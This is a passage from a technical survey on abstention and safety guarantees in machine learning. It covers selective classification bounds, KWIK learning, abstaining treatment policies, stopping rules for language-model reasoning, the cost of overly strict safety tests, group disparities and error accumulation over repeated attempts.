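The bound is the highest error rate at which so few errors would still be plausible. For example, 3 errors in 400 decided cases give an observed rate of 0.75% and an upper bound of about 1.9% at 95% confidence. With 5,000 held-out cases, the search tries 13 thresholds and runs each test at an error level of δ/13. The insulin program made the same correction for its 27 candidates.

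The proof appears to have a gap here, because the search picks each threshold after seeing results on the same data. A strict correction would divide δ by the number of thresholds the search could have reached, possibly as many as 5,000. At δ = 0.001, that would widen the margin of error by about a third.

The method worked well on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. The network was wrong about 6.5% of the images when it had to label all of them. Geifman and El-Yaniv set δ to 0.001 and checked the results on about 5,000 further images:

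| Limit on selective risk | Error rate on decided images | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.92% | 78.6% |
| 2% | 1.49% | 84.7% |
| 5% | 4.86% | 96.0% |

On ImageNet, a much harder dataset, the network classified almost 60% of the images. For those images, they guaranteed with 99.9% confidence that the right label would be among the network's five best guesses at least 98% of the time.

The confidence score only has to rank the cases. A poor ranking does not invalidate the bound, but it makes abstention less useful. When the network had to name the single right label for ImageNet images and answered on 60% of them, its error rate was 10% if the images were ranked by its largest output. The error rate was more than 20% if they were ranked by how much the answer varied when parts of the network were randomly switched off.

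*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) extends such guarantees from right-or-wrong labels to losses of any size, such as the squared error in predicting how long a patient will stay in intensive care. Bai and Jin distinguish the loss per case *received* from the loss per case *decided*. If a system receives 1,000 cases, decides 10 of them and gets 5 wrong, its error rate is 0.5% per case received and 50% per case decided. The first measure suits a user who needs to keep total losses under a fixed limit, and the second suits one who wants to rely on each decision.

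To limit the loss per case received, their method uses labelled cases to compute a number e ≥ 0 for each new case, such that the average of L × e is at most 1, where L is the unknown loss on a scale from 0 to 1. The system decides a case only if e is at least 1/α. For those cases, L is at most α × L × e, so the average loss per case received is at most α. To limit the loss per case decided, the method passes the values of e for a whole batch to a multiple-testing procedure.

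These limits hold for any number of labelled cases if the new cases come from the same source. But like the limit in conformal policy control, they apply to an average over data sets, whereas Geifman and El-Yaniv aim for a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) adds that such a method does not guarantee any minimum coverage on a finite sample.

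Selective risk is awkward to control because it is a ratio whose numerator and denominator both change with the threshold. If 2 of 20 decided cases are wrong, the rate is 10%, and lowering the threshold to admit 20 more correct answers reduces it to 5%. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) explains that the standard theorem of conformal risk control doesn't apply directly because it assumes that the loss moves in only one direction as the threshold changes. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) warns that an overall limit can also hide a much higher error rate in a minority group.

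### Learning with no mistakes allowed

A limit on selective risk tolerates some errors. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, study learners that may make none. In this framework, known as KWIK, a learner receives one input after another. For each it either makes a prediction or answers "I don't know", and after an "I don't know" it observes the true answer, possibly with random noise. If any prediction is off by more than ε, the whole run counts as a failure. The learner must meet two requirements:

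- The probability of a failed run is at most δ.
- The number of "I don't know" answers never exceeds a bound B(ε, δ).

The inputs may arrive in any order, even one chosen to make learning difficult. But the learner is given a class of rules guaranteed to contain the true one.

Li and colleagues illustrate the idea with a program that looks for the lowest-cost route and has so far tried only the middle one, which costs 13. Ordinary regression on that experience estimates that the other routes cost 14, so the program would take the middle route forever, although the top route costs only 12. A KWIK learner predicts a cost only if it follows from what the learner has observed. The cost of the top route does not, so the learner outputs "I don't know" and the program tries that route. Where experiments are dangerous, the program could ask for help instead.

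Some classes need few such answers. In another of their examples, the owner of a bar wants to predict fights. One patron always starts a fight unless a certain other patron is there to keep the peace. With 20 patrons there are over a million possible groups but only 20 × 19 = 380 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker. The learner keeps a list of the pairs that fit everything it has seen. If all of them imply the same prediction, it makes that prediction. If not, it says "I don't know", and the answer rules out at least one pair. It therefore says "I don't know" at most 379 times. Noise raises the number. Estimating a single probability to within 0.05, with δ = 0.05, takes

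ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) = ln(40) / 0.005 ≈ 738

such answers.

Other classes are easy for an ordinary learner but almost impossible for a KWIK learner. Suppose exactly one of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations of 20 drugs causes a severe reaction. An ordinary learner can predict that every combination is safe, and its first mistake identifies the dangerous one. A KWIK learner can't predict that a new combination is safe, because it might be the dangerous one, and each safe combination it observes rules out only itself. In the worst case, it outputs "I don't know" 1,048,575 times.

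*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, by Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, shows how much a few permitted mistakes can help. In a version of one of its examples, a learner starts with a class of a million rules and is allowed one mistake. It counts how many of the remaining rules predict each answer. If fewer than 1,000 are in the minority, it goes with the majority, and otherwise it says "I don't know". Each "I don't know" eliminates at least 1,000 rules, so the learner can say it at most 1,000 times before its first mistake. A mistake leaves fewer than 1,000 rules, which the learner can work through one at a time. The total number of "I don't know" answers is at most about 2,000, compared with 999,999 when no mistakes are allowed. A refined version needs about 1,400, and with two permitted mistakes about 300 are enough.

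Whether that trade is acceptable depends on how harmful the mistake is. For a spam filter, it is clearly acceptable. In the drug example, the single mistake is the severe reaction that the hospital wanted to prevent. A hospital that will not accept it needs another source of knowledge, such as pharmacology, to narrow the class of rules.

### Treatment policies that abstain where they disagree

When a program chooses between treatments, a patient's record does not show what the other treatment would have done. Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, developed a method for this case. Their policy looks at a patient's characteristics and returns treatment 1, treatment 0 or an abstention. An abstention earns

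(outcome under 1 + outcome under 0) / 2 + p,

which is the average result of tossing a coin between the treatments, plus a small bonus p. Outcomes lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose 62% of a group of patients recover with one treatment and 60% with the other. The right choice earns 0.62, the wrong one 0.60, and with p = 0.02 an abstention earns 0.63. If the rates are 70% and 60%, the right choice earns 0.70 and an abstention only 0.67. In general, abstaining beats even the right choice when the treatments differ by less than 2p. When the difference is larger, choosing a treatment is better than abstaining if the policy can identify the better one.

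The algorithm starts from a set of permitted policies, such as all decision trees of depth three:

1. Split the records into two halves.
2. On the first half, find the policy with the highest estimated value. Call it the leader.
3. Keep every policy whose estimated value is close enough to the leader's that the difference could be due to chance.
4. Turn each of these policies into an abstaining one. Where it agrees with the leader, it makes the same choice, and where they disagree, it abstains.
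5. On the second half, choose the abstaining policy with the highest estimated value, including the bonus.

The estimates use importance sampling, so the basic version requires the probability with which each patient received each treatment. It does not have to model how the effect of treatment depends on a patient's characteristics, a relationship that can be complicated. For records where the probabilities are unknown, another version estimates them along with the expected outcome of each treatment given a patient's characteristics, which adds an error term.

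Regret is the amount by which a policy falls short of the best permitted policy. Sawarni and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most a constant times

(d ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / (p n κ²).

Here n is the number of records, d measures the complexity of the set of policies, and κ is the smallest probability any patient had of receiving either treatment. Apart from the logarithm, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Without abstention or further assumptions, the best possible rate is generally 1/√n. Having 100 times as much data reduces a 1/n bound to a hundredth of its size, but a 1/√n bound only to a tenth.

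The bonus produces the faster rate because it pays most when the data are least informative. Let D be the largest share of patients on whom two of the near-best policies disagree. When D is small, the policies are almost the same, and chance can distort a comparison between them only a little. This error is proportional to √D. When D is large, some policy abstains on many patients and collects a bonus proportional to D. The regret is therefore at most about

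a√D − bD,

where a is proportional to 1/√n and b is proportional to p. Whatever D is, this cannot exceed a²/(4b), which is proportional to 1/(pn). With a = 0.02 and b = 0.05, the maximum is 0.002. Four times as much data halves a and reduces the maximum to 0.0005. Without the bonus, D could be as large as 1, and the same increase in data would only reduce the bound from 0.02 to 0.01.

The rate is fast partly because the abstaining policy receives a bonus that the best permitted policy does not. If abstaining just means tossing a coin, with no bonus, the proven rate is 1/√n again. The result is most useful when the bonus reflects a real benefit, for instance when a specialist sees the uncertain patients and does better than chance by at least p. The bound also has p in the denominator, so if the specialist's advantage is a tenth as large, reaching the same regret takes about ten times as much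 data.

The bonus can also be seen as insurance against changes in treatment outcomes. Suppose outcomes might be worse than the records suggest by up to α on average, with that total shared between the two treatments. A policy that commits to one treatment can lose α, but a coin toss loses at most α/2 because the full loss cannot fall on both treatments. Maximising value in the worst case is the same problem as maximising value with a bonus of α/2. This approach would suit a health service that has to decide who gets an updated vaccine when it has outcomes only for the previous version.

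### Testing the policy with its abstentions filled in

Sawarni and colleagues also use their method to propose candidates for a safety test. They run it on training data with several bonuses, from small to large, and replace every abstention with the baseline's decision. They then test each resulting policy on separate data and return the first whose improvement over the baseline has a lower confidence bound above zero. With k bonuses, each test uses an error level of δ/k. The guarantee is approximate, like that of a t-test.

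A candidate policy is easier to approve if it follows the baseline wherever a change wouldn't help. Suppose a new treatment rule helps 20% of patients and makes no difference to the other 80%. A candidate that changes treatment only for those 20% has the same average benefit as one that changes it for everyone, but its measured difference from the baseline is less noisy, because patients whose treatment stays the same contribute exactly zero. If the noise per changed patient is the same throughout, it needs only a fifth as many test records. SPIBB, described in the previous section, also copies the baseline where it is uncertain, but it measures uncertainty by counting records, whereas this method uses disagreement between good policies.

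Sawarni and colleagues compared the procedure with two versions of High Confidence Policy Improvement, the 2015 algorithm of Thomas and colleagues. One version used a t-test and the other an exact bound on clipped returns. They also included a simpler method that tests the policy with the highest estimated value. They simulated data for 200 to 5,000 patients and varied the noise and the quality of the baseline. They used five bonuses between 0 and 0.20 and set δ to 0.05.

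Across more than 2,000 repetitions, the new procedure returned a policy worse than the baseline at most 5% of the time. The simpler method did best with 500 patients or fewer. With 1,000 or more, the new procedure found an improvement most often, and the policies it returned had the largest average gain.

The comparison with the simpler method is the most informative about abstention, because that method uses the same kind of test. The exact version of High Confidence Policy Improvement has a stronger guarantee, so it would have returned fewer policies even with equally good candidates. The simulated problem suited abstention, because the benefit of treatment changed gradually from positive to negative and about a fifth of patients had a treatment effect between -0.2 and 0.2. The paper's main text gives 100 repetitions per setting, but its appendix gives 500. With 100 repetitions, an observed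 error rate of 5% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the result for any single setting is imprecise.

### Abandoning a line of reasoning

A language model that solves a mathematics problem step by step may go wrong early and then write pages of useless reasoning. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, let the model abstain partway through. A correct final answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and abstaining earns r, a value between 0 and 1. After every token (a word or part of a word), a small neural network called a probe uses the model's internal state to estimate the probability that the final answer will be correct. This probability is the expected reward for continuing, so the model abstains if the estimate falls below r.

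This is Chow's rule with c = 1 − r, applied at each token. With r = 0.9, the model stops when its probability of error exceeds 10%. The researchers train the probe on finished solutions and label every position by whether the final answer was correct.

If the estimates were perfect, the rule would never do worse on average than a model that always finishes, or one that decides whether to abstain before it starts. It could still stop too early. Suppose r = 0.5 and the current probability of success is 0.4, but the next step will reveal whether it is 0.8 or 0. The rule stops and earns 0.5. A model that took one more step and then decided would earn 0.8 half the time and 0.5 otherwise, or 0.65 on average. Davidov and colleagues recognise that waiting can help, and when they prove that the rule beats a check at a fixed later point, they assume that unpromising lines of reasoning don't recover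 before then.

They tested the rule on two small open models, Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the models had the following accuracy on the problems they answered when they abstained on 90%:

| Model | No abstention | Best other method | Stopping during reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 75% | 91% |

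On 100 problems, Phi-3-mini would thus give about 6 right answers and 4 wrong ones, instead of 16 right and 84 wrong. On easier school problems, both models' accuracy rose from just under 90% to 92% when they abstained on 10% of the problems. A probe trained on one set of problems worked almost as well on the other. Stopping partway saved 63% to 86% as much computation as abstaining before the start when the models abstained on 10% of problems, and 92% to 95% as much when they abstained on 90%.

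These experiments set the threshold to produce a chosen rate of abstention, and the actual rate differed from the chosen one by about 1.2 percentage points on average. This method does not guarantee an error rate. A user who wants such a guarantee could treat the probe's estimate as a confidence score and test the threshold on held-out problems, as Geifman and El-Yaniv do for images.

### Declining a case and refusing a policy

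An abstaining policy and an algorithm that may return no policy both leave the decision to a fallback when the evidence is weak. Either can meet its safety limit by always using the fallback, so users also need to measure the policy's coverage or the algorithm's usefulness. The quality of the fallback matters in both cases. Chow's c is an explicit penalty for using it, while a Seldonian constraint includes no such penalty.

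The error level δ resembles Bai and Jin's loss per case received, because it limits unsafe policies as a share of all data sets, including those on which the algorithm returns nothing. For single cases, users can instead limit errors as a share of the cases the system decides, which is more informative, because they can measure how often it is wrong over thousands of decisions. A hospital that runs a policy-learning algorithm only once gets at most one policy, so it has no comparable record.

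Abstention also assumes that a policy is already in use. A confidence threshold determines which scans the program reads, but not whether the hospital should install the program. That decision comes first, and the safety test should cover the program, the threshold and the people who take the remaining cases together. Sawarni and colleagues do this by filling in the abstentions before the test, so a candidate that abstains on every patient is identical to the baseline and the test cannot approve it as an improvement.

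The analogy is weakest when decisions affect what happens next. Chow's rule adds up the losses from separate cases, which is reasonable for scans, because misreading one does not change the next patient's tumour. But an insulin dose at noon changes the blood sugar reading at dinner. Suppose a dosing rule is wrong 2% of the time in ordinary situations, but each mistake puts the patient in an unusual state where the next dose is wrong half the time. A test on the physician's records, where those states are rare, would show an error rate of about 2%, but in use the rate would settle at about 3.8%. If the limit was 3%, the rule would pass the test but exceed the limit in use, and more records of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

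A test of a whole policy can account for the later consequences of each dose if it weights complete histories, as importance sampling does, because the return includes those consequences. KWIK learning also allows for them, since its guarantee holds for any sequence of inputs, including one that the learner's own behaviour produces. Li and colleagues designed the framework for that purpose, but the guarantee can require a very large number of "I don't know" answers. Sawarni and colleagues consider only one decision per patient, so their guarantee doesn't cover a course of treatment.

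A policy that abstains in unusual states can stop one mistake from leading to another, if it detects those states. But a physician who takes over after several bad doses has to treat the blood sugar level those doses produced. This fallback may do worse than the physician's records suggest, because those records come from patients the physician treated from the start.

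## What unnecessary refusals cost

When an algorithm rejects a safe candidate policy, the baseline stays in use until someone collects more data and tries again. In the meantime, patients or applicants go without the improvement, a loss that is easy to overlook because nothing visibly goes wrong. How long they wait depends mainly on how much data the safety test needs to certify a safe policy.

### The price of waiting

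Suppose a candidate's true g is −0.05, and the individual estimates of g have a standard deviation of 0.2 and a range of 1. The candidate meets the constraint comfortably, but in an unlucky test set it looks worse than it is. With δ = 0.05, the number of test points it needs to pass 90% of the time is about

((√(ln(20)/2) + 1.28 × 0.2) / 0.05)² ≈ 880 with Hoeffding's inequality, and

((1.66 × 0.2 + 1.28 × 0.2) / 0.05)² ≈ 140 with the t-test.

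The term with 1.28 allows for bad luck, because a sample average lands more than 1.28 standard errors above the true value 10% of the time. With fewer points, the candidate passes less often:

| Test points | Passes with Hoeffding | Passes with the t-test |
|---|---|---|
| 46 | almost never | 50% |
| 140 | 0.1% | 90% |
| 400 | 13% | over 99.9% |
| 600 | 50% | over 99.9% |
| 880 | 90% | over 99.9% |

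A clinic that sees 20 patients a day needs 44 days to collect 880 test points and 7 days to collect 140. If the new policy would prevent one hypoglycaemic episode a day, waiting the extra 37 days for the stricter test would result in 37 more episodes.

The t-test's speed has to be weighed against its weaker guarantee. Suppose three in four candidates are safe. The t-test then prevents an average of about 28 episodes per candidate. If its assumptions hold, it also accepts at most 5% of the unsafe candidates, or 1.25% of all candidates, while Hoeffding's inequality accepts almost no unsafe candidates here. The t-test is therefore the better choice unless one false acceptance would cause more than about 2,200 episodes before somebody reversed it.

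The t-test can do much worse when harms are rare. In the earlier example, a policy harms 1% of patients when the limit is 0.5%. A test set of 140 patients has a 24% chance of including no harmed patients, and the t-test then accepts the policy. At that error rate, the break-even point falls to about 450 episodes. If the harm is death rather than a treatable episode, the clinic has good reason to wait the 44 days.

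### Why safe candidates fail

Much of the wait under Hoeffding's inequality comes from guarding against distributions that don't resemble the data. In the example, a candidate exactly at the limit would pass at most about once in a million test sets of 880 points, although the user accepted 1 in 20. In the 2015 simulation by Thomas and colleagues, a different exact bound was also much stricter than required. It made no errors in 100,000 trials at each sample size, so its error rate was below about 3 in 100,000, although 5% was allowed. To pass a safe candidate 90% of the time, even a perfectly calibrated test would need about three times as much data at that error rate as at 5%.

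The algorithm cannot reuse search data for the test. If it reserves 80% of the records for testing, it needs 1,100 records to get 880 test points, and the wait grows from 44 days to 55. If it reserves 60%, as in the UMass Amherst tutorial, the wait grows to 73 days.

Each additional constraint gives a candidate another chance to fail. If a candidate has a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it passes all five only 59% of the time. To restore the overall chance to 90%, the candidate must have a 98% chance of passing each test, which takes about 220 data points with the t-test instead of 140. If the user also wants all five guarantees to hold jointly at δ = 0.05, and so runs each test at 0.01, the number rises to about 300.

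When the harmful outcome is rare, certifying a policy can take many patients even if the policy is well within the limit. Suppose a policy causes a severe reaction in 1 patient in 2,000, and the limit is 1 in 1,000. The algorithm could certify it from about 3,000 patients if none had a reaction. But there is a 78% chance that at least one patient in a group that size will have a reaction, so the algorithm usually refuses. A test that passes this policy 90% of the time needs about 25,500 patients and allows up to 17 reactions.

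The last source of unnecessary refusals is a candidate policy too close to the safety limit. The number of test points needed to certify a candidate scales with the inverse square of its margin, so with a limit of 0, a candidate at −0.01 needs 25 times as many as one at −0.05. Choosing a candidate with a larger margin usually means giving up some performance.

### What unlimited data would fix

In 2019 Metevier and colleagues introduced RobinHood, a Seldonian algorithm for problems with one decision per case and a user-defined fairness measure. According to UMass, the probability of a refusal approaches zero as the amount of data grows, provided that some solution satisfies every constraint by a margin. Weber and colleagues later asked for this property, which is called consistency.

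Consistency sets no limit on how much data the algorithm may need, so a bank with 10,000 records cannot tell from the theorem how likely a refusal is. For any number of records, there are problems that have a fair solution but on which the algorithm will almost certainly refuse. With a million test points and the standard deviation and range used above, a test based on Hoeffding's inequality passes a candidate with g = −0.0005 less than once in 5,000 attempts. A useful guarantee would have to account for the margin, the noise and the sample size, and the user does not know the margin in advance.

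A UMass tutorial shows that refusals can persist even as the data grow. Its regression algorithm minimises the mean squared error, but the constraints require that error to stay between 1.25 and 2.0. With little data, the algorithm returns no solution. With more data, the share of runs that return one rises, then levels off at around 80%.

The search probably causes this plateau. The best permitted solution lies at the lower limit of 1.25, so the search moves as close to that limit as its safety margin allows. That margin is twice the test's expected margin of error, and both shrink at the same rate with more data. With δ = 0.1 and a 40/60 split, a rough calculation gives a pass rate of 79% at every large sample size. More data therefore make the solution slightly better but do not make refusals rarer. If the search's margin shrank more slowly than the test's, the solution would be slightly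 less accurate but, with enough data, would pass almost every time.

*Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) argues that RobinHood's black-box search and high-probability guarantee make the algorithm hard to scale to large, high-dimensional data sets and might force severe trade-offs between performance and fairness.

### Testing several candidates

The 2015 algorithm stakes everything on one candidate, which it chooses with a fifth of the data. If that choice is unlucky, the algorithm refuses even when a slightly different policy would have passed. Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024), in *CSPI-MT*, let the algorithm test several candidates. Their method is for threshold policies, which treat everybody whose score is at or above a cutoff:

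1. On 20% of the data, find the cutoff with the highest estimated probability of passing.
2. Consider cutoffs with larger estimated gains, starting with those whose estimates are most correlated with the first. Add each one if the whole group is still predicted to pass.
3. Test the group on the other 80% of the data, with lower bounds on the improvement that hold for all its members at once.
4. Among the cutoffs that pass, return the one with the highest estimated gain. If none passes, keep the baseline.

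Bounds that hold jointly have to be wider than a single bound, but the increase can be small. Two neighbouring cutoffs treat almost everybody the same way, so their estimates tend to be wrong together. The method simulates 10,000 sets of correlated errors to estimate the increase. To keep a 90% chance of passing, five candidates with unrelated errors would each need about 50% more data, while five nearly identical ones would need almost no extra data.

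The method also replaces plain importance sampling with a less noisy doubly robust estimate, like the one in the teamwork experiments.

Cho and colleagues compared their method with the 2015 algorithm, adapted to bound the difference between two policies. Two of their tests were simulations with treatment effects that were small compared with the noise. A third resampled data from an experiment that assigned 33,797 unemployed people in France to privately or publicly run job counselling. The score was age, and the outcome was whether the person found work within six months. With a permitted error rate of 5%, the new method passed a policy more than twice as often as the t-test version of the old algorithm in the simulations, and 50% more often on the French data. The version of the old algorithm with an exact bound never found an improvement, although at least half the candidates were better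 than the baseline.

Testing several candidates doesn't seem to account for most of this gain. A simpler version, CSPI, uses the same estimates but tests only one cutoff, and it also more than doubled the pass rate in the simulations. Testing several candidates helped most in the simulation where treatment had no effect on most people. The outcome model in the simulations had the correct form, which a real user cannot count on, and this may explain the smaller gain on the French data.

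To check the error rate, the researchers simulated a treatment that slightly harmed everyone and used treating nobody as the baseline. Picking the cutoff with the highest estimated gain made things worse more than 80% of the time, while all the methods with a safety test stayed within the permitted error rate. The paper gives the sample size for this check as 12,000 in one place and 2,000 in another. The discrepancy matters because the guarantee becomes exact only as the number of records approaches infinity.

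The method also assumes that the old treatment decisions depended only on recorded characteristics, that everybody had some chance of either treatment, and that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome. A randomised experiment usually satisfies the first two assumptions. Hospital records may not, for example if doctors chose treatments partly by how ill a patient looked.

### Choosing and testing on the same data

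*CSPI-MT* still splits the data in two, and when effects are weak, a policy that looks safe in one part often fails in the other. A year later, *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to use the same records for both choosing and testing a policy.

Instead of separating the search from the test, SNPL limits the influence of lucky records by making the choice insensitive to any single one. A selection procedure is ε-stable if replacing one record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. SNPL achieves this as follows:

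1. Compute a lower confidence bound for each policy on the list.
2. Add random noise to each bound and to the threshold of zero.
3. Shortlist the policies whose noisy bound exceeds the noisy threshold, and stop when the shortlist is full.
4. Recompute the bounds for the shortlist without noise, on the same data but at a stricter error level.
5. Return the shortlisted policy with the highest estimated benefit among those that pass. If none passes, keep the baseline.

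The stricter level is

δ′ = (δ − η) × exp(−nε²/2 − ε√(n ln(2/η)/2)),

where n is the number of records and η is a small number that the algorithm chooses to make δ′ as large as possible. In their experiments, Cho and colleagues set δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1/√n, which makes δ′ about 0.081. This is a small price for using every record twice. The shortlist had room for 10 policies out of 2,949, so the final bounds had to allow for far fewer comparisons. In large samples this roughly halves the data needed compared with a correction for the full list.

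The data came from a technology company's experiment with text messages. The goal was to keep more users without raising the cost of messages by more than 50%, and the algorithm required evidence on both points. The comparison methods were data splitting, with 25%, 50% or 75% of the records used for the search, and a test of every policy with a correction for their number. Cho and colleagues ran each method 300 times on resampled data:

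- With exact bounds and 8,000 records, SNPL found an acceptable policy in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 20% for the best alternative. This is the 300% improvement that the paper reports.
- With 12,000 records, the figures were 99% and 34%, and the average benefit was 150% higher.
- With approximate bounds and 1,000 records, SNPL's advantage was about 50%.

SNPL never returned a policy that broke the constraints. When data splitting with approximate bounds had 500 records or fewer and used 75% of them for the search, up to 44% of the policies it returned broke the constraints. That split left at most 125 records for a test that relies on large samples.

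SNPL's advantage depends on weak signals and a long list of policies. In a simulation with clearer effects and 2,500 policies, SNPL found an improvement in only 20% of runs, while testing every policy found one in 54% and data splitting, with a quarter of the data used for the search, found one in 51%. With 500 policies, SNPL's rate was 19% and testing every policy reached 63%. When the evidence is strong, SNPL's noise and small shortlist cause it to discard policies that would have passed. Cho and colleagues say their settings are meant for weak signals, so a user has to judge the signal's strength, preferably from other data, before choosing a method.

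The exact version assumes independent records, outcomes within known limits and known treatment probabilities (one half in this experiment). The list of policies must also be fixed without using the records that test them. The company used nearly all of its roughly 1.2 million records to build the list, which left about 13,000 for SNPL. The method therefore avoided a second split of the data but still relied on this first one. An organisation with only 13,000 records would need to write its list from prior knowledge or set aside some of those records to build it.

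Neither method covers sequences of decisions, such as the doses in a course of insulin. For these, a user can still reduce refusals by copying the baseline policy where records are scarce, as SPIBB does. Relaxing the safety requirement would also reduce refusals, but it would make the algorithm less safe.

### Small groups wait longest

An average delay can hide large differences between people. Suppose 1 in 20 of the clinic's patients belongs to a minority group, and the candidate is equally good for everybody. The clinic sees one such patient a day. It needs 880 days of data, almost two and a half years, to show with Hoeffding's inequality that the candidate is safe for this group, or 140 days with the t-test. For the majority, it needs about 46 days with Hoeffding's inequality or a little over 7 with the t-test.

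The clinic then has to choose which patients bear the delay or the risk. If it requires a separate guarantee for each group before changing any treatment, everybody waits for the smallest group's guarantee. If it adopts the policy one group at a time, the minority stays on the old treatment for more than two years longer. A single test of the overall average takes only 44 days, but a harm confined to 5% of patients barely changes that average, so the minority gets the new treatment without much evidence that it is safe for them.

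A constraint on the gap between two groups is also hard to certify when one group has few records. With 950 records from one group and 50 from the other, the estimated gap has about five times the variance it would have with 500 from each. If the existing model is biased, a false refusal hurts the people the constraint is meant to protect by leaving it in place.

### Abstention can widen the gap between groups

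Abstention on single cases can also benefit some groups more than others. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested classifiers on five data sets of photographs, chest X-rays and text. In each, the classifier could learn a misleading shortcut. For example, patients with fluid around the lung often have a chest tube, so a classifier may learn to look for the tube. It then misses patients with fluid but no tube, who may still need treatment.

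As the classifiers abstained more, their average accuracy on the remaining cases rose on all five data sets, but the group with the lowest initial accuracy benefited much less. On MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half the cases raised that group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%, widening the gap from 12 points to 20. The worst group's accuracy fell on a data set of celebrity photographs, and sometimes rose and sometimes fell on the other three.

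Accuracy can fall because a shortcut produces errors that are confident. Jones and colleagues give each case a margin, which is the classifier's confidence if it is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong. A classifier with threshold τ abstains when the margin is between −τ and τ, so its accuracy on the rest is

Pr(margin ≥ τ) / (Pr(margin ≥ τ) + Pr(margin ≤ −τ)).

Suppose the margins in one group follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Raising the abstention threshold τ from 0 to 1 increases accuracy on the cases the classifier still decides from 84% to 96%. In a second group with mean −0.5 and the same standard deviation, the same change reduces accuracy from 31% to 18%, because most of the remaining decisions are confident mistakes. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of symmetric distributions, abstention raises accuracy in groups that start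 above 50% and lowers it in groups that start below.

They also compared the classifiers with a hypothetical one that makes the same number of right and wrong decisions but abstains without regard to group. The real classifiers did substantially worse for the worst group, so the original accuracy gap between groups explains only part of the uneven result.

When the researchers trained the models to minimise the worst group's loss instead of the average loss, the groups started with similar accuracies, and abstention then raised accuracy in every group. Small gaps remained on two data sets, and the method requires a group label for every training example, which many organisations do not record.

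A recent follow-up suggests that the effect depends on the measure of confidence and on the data. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) studied three models that classify an image by comparing it with text descriptions. They tested the models on pictures of birds against land or water, measuring confidence by how far the top label's score exceeded the second's. When the models were set to answer on 80% of the images, their answer rate for the group they answered least often was 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall rate. Using the top label's raw score instead cut this gap to between 4 and 6 points, but raised the overall error rate by about 2 points.

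On NICO++, a set of everyday objects in six contexts, the same switch raised the error rate in the worst context by 5 to 7 points and barely improved coverage for one of the models. Neither score was clearly worse for that context than spreading abstentions evenly. The pattern that Jones and colleagues found is therefore a risk, especially where a model relies on a shortcut, but abstaining does not always produce it. Sahoo and colleagues recommend checking coverage and errors for each group, and comparing any supposed improvement with the effect of adding random noise to the scores.

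Accuracy on the decided cases also doesn't measure what happens to people whose cases the system declines to decide. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) examine this under British law, using hypothetical systems for consumer credit and for predicting reoffending. Applicants from groups with little credit history get more uncertain predictions, so an abstaining system sends more of them to a loan officer. They wait longer, and the outcome depends more on which officer they get. The officer can't predict whether they will repay any better than the model can. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this two-track process risks unlawful discrimination under the Equality Act 2010, even if the confidence threshold is the same for everyone.

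They prefer to show the officer every prediction and attach a warning to the uncertain ones. This keeps the information available, and they consider it easier to defend as proportionate, though still legally risky. It is unclear whether officers would make better decisions this way, since people often rely too much on a model's advice and find uncertainty hard to interpret. The argument also depends on the institution being honest. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns of "strategic abstention", in which an organisation uses uncertainty as an excuse to defer people it would rather not serve.

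Another option is to change the rule for abstaining. The method in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) abstains only when the data contain enough evidence to reject both possible predictions for a subgroup, so uncertainty or a lack of records alone does not cause it to abstain. But a small subgroup rarely supplies enough evidence to reject either prediction. Its members will usually get a prediction based on less evidence than predictions for larger subgroups.

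## Repeated attempts and the error rate

A developer whose algorithm returns "No Solution Found" will often retrain and try again. The error level δ applies to one run of the algorithm, so a series of attempts can be much more likely to end with an unsafe policy than any single attempt.

### How the errors add up

Suppose a developer keeps trying new candidates until one passes the safety test. Every candidate is unsafe, and each has a 0.05 probability of passing when tested on fresh data. Each run satisfies δ = 0.05, but the probability of accepting an unsafe policy within k attempts is 1 − 0.95^k, which is 23% for 5 attempts, 51% for 14 and 92% for 50.

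Even when some candidates are safe, retrying until one passes can often return an unsafe policy. If one candidate in ten is safe, and the test passes 90% of safe candidates and 5% of unsafe ones, each attempt has a 9% chance of accepting a safe policy and a 4.5% chance of accepting an unsafe one. The first policy to pass is therefore unsafe one time in three.

Errors accumulate over repeated attempts as they do when one run tests many candidates, except that nobody fixes the number of attempts in advance. Fresh test data for each attempt are expensive, so developers tend to reuse the data they have. If they choose candidates without regard to earlier results, reuse does little extra harm, because the total error probability over k tests is at most kδ (the union bound) whether or not the tests share data.

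Reusing test data becomes dangerous when earlier results influence later candidates. A candidate then depends on the data used to test it, so a confidence bound that assumes independence is no longer valid. *The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) gives an example in which a scientist looks for predictors of an outcome among factors that have no connection to it. The scientist tests each factor separately and sees a slight positive or negative correlation that is due to chance. The scientist then combines all the factors, counting each one in the direction of its correlation in the test data.

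With 25 factors, the correlation of this combination is typically about 4 standard errors above zero. The threshold after correcting for 26 tests is only about 2.9 standard errors, so the worthless combination passes about 97% of the time. With 100 factors, its correlation is typically 8 standard errors above zero. Dividing δ by the number of tests therefore gives no protection if the developer can see the scores.

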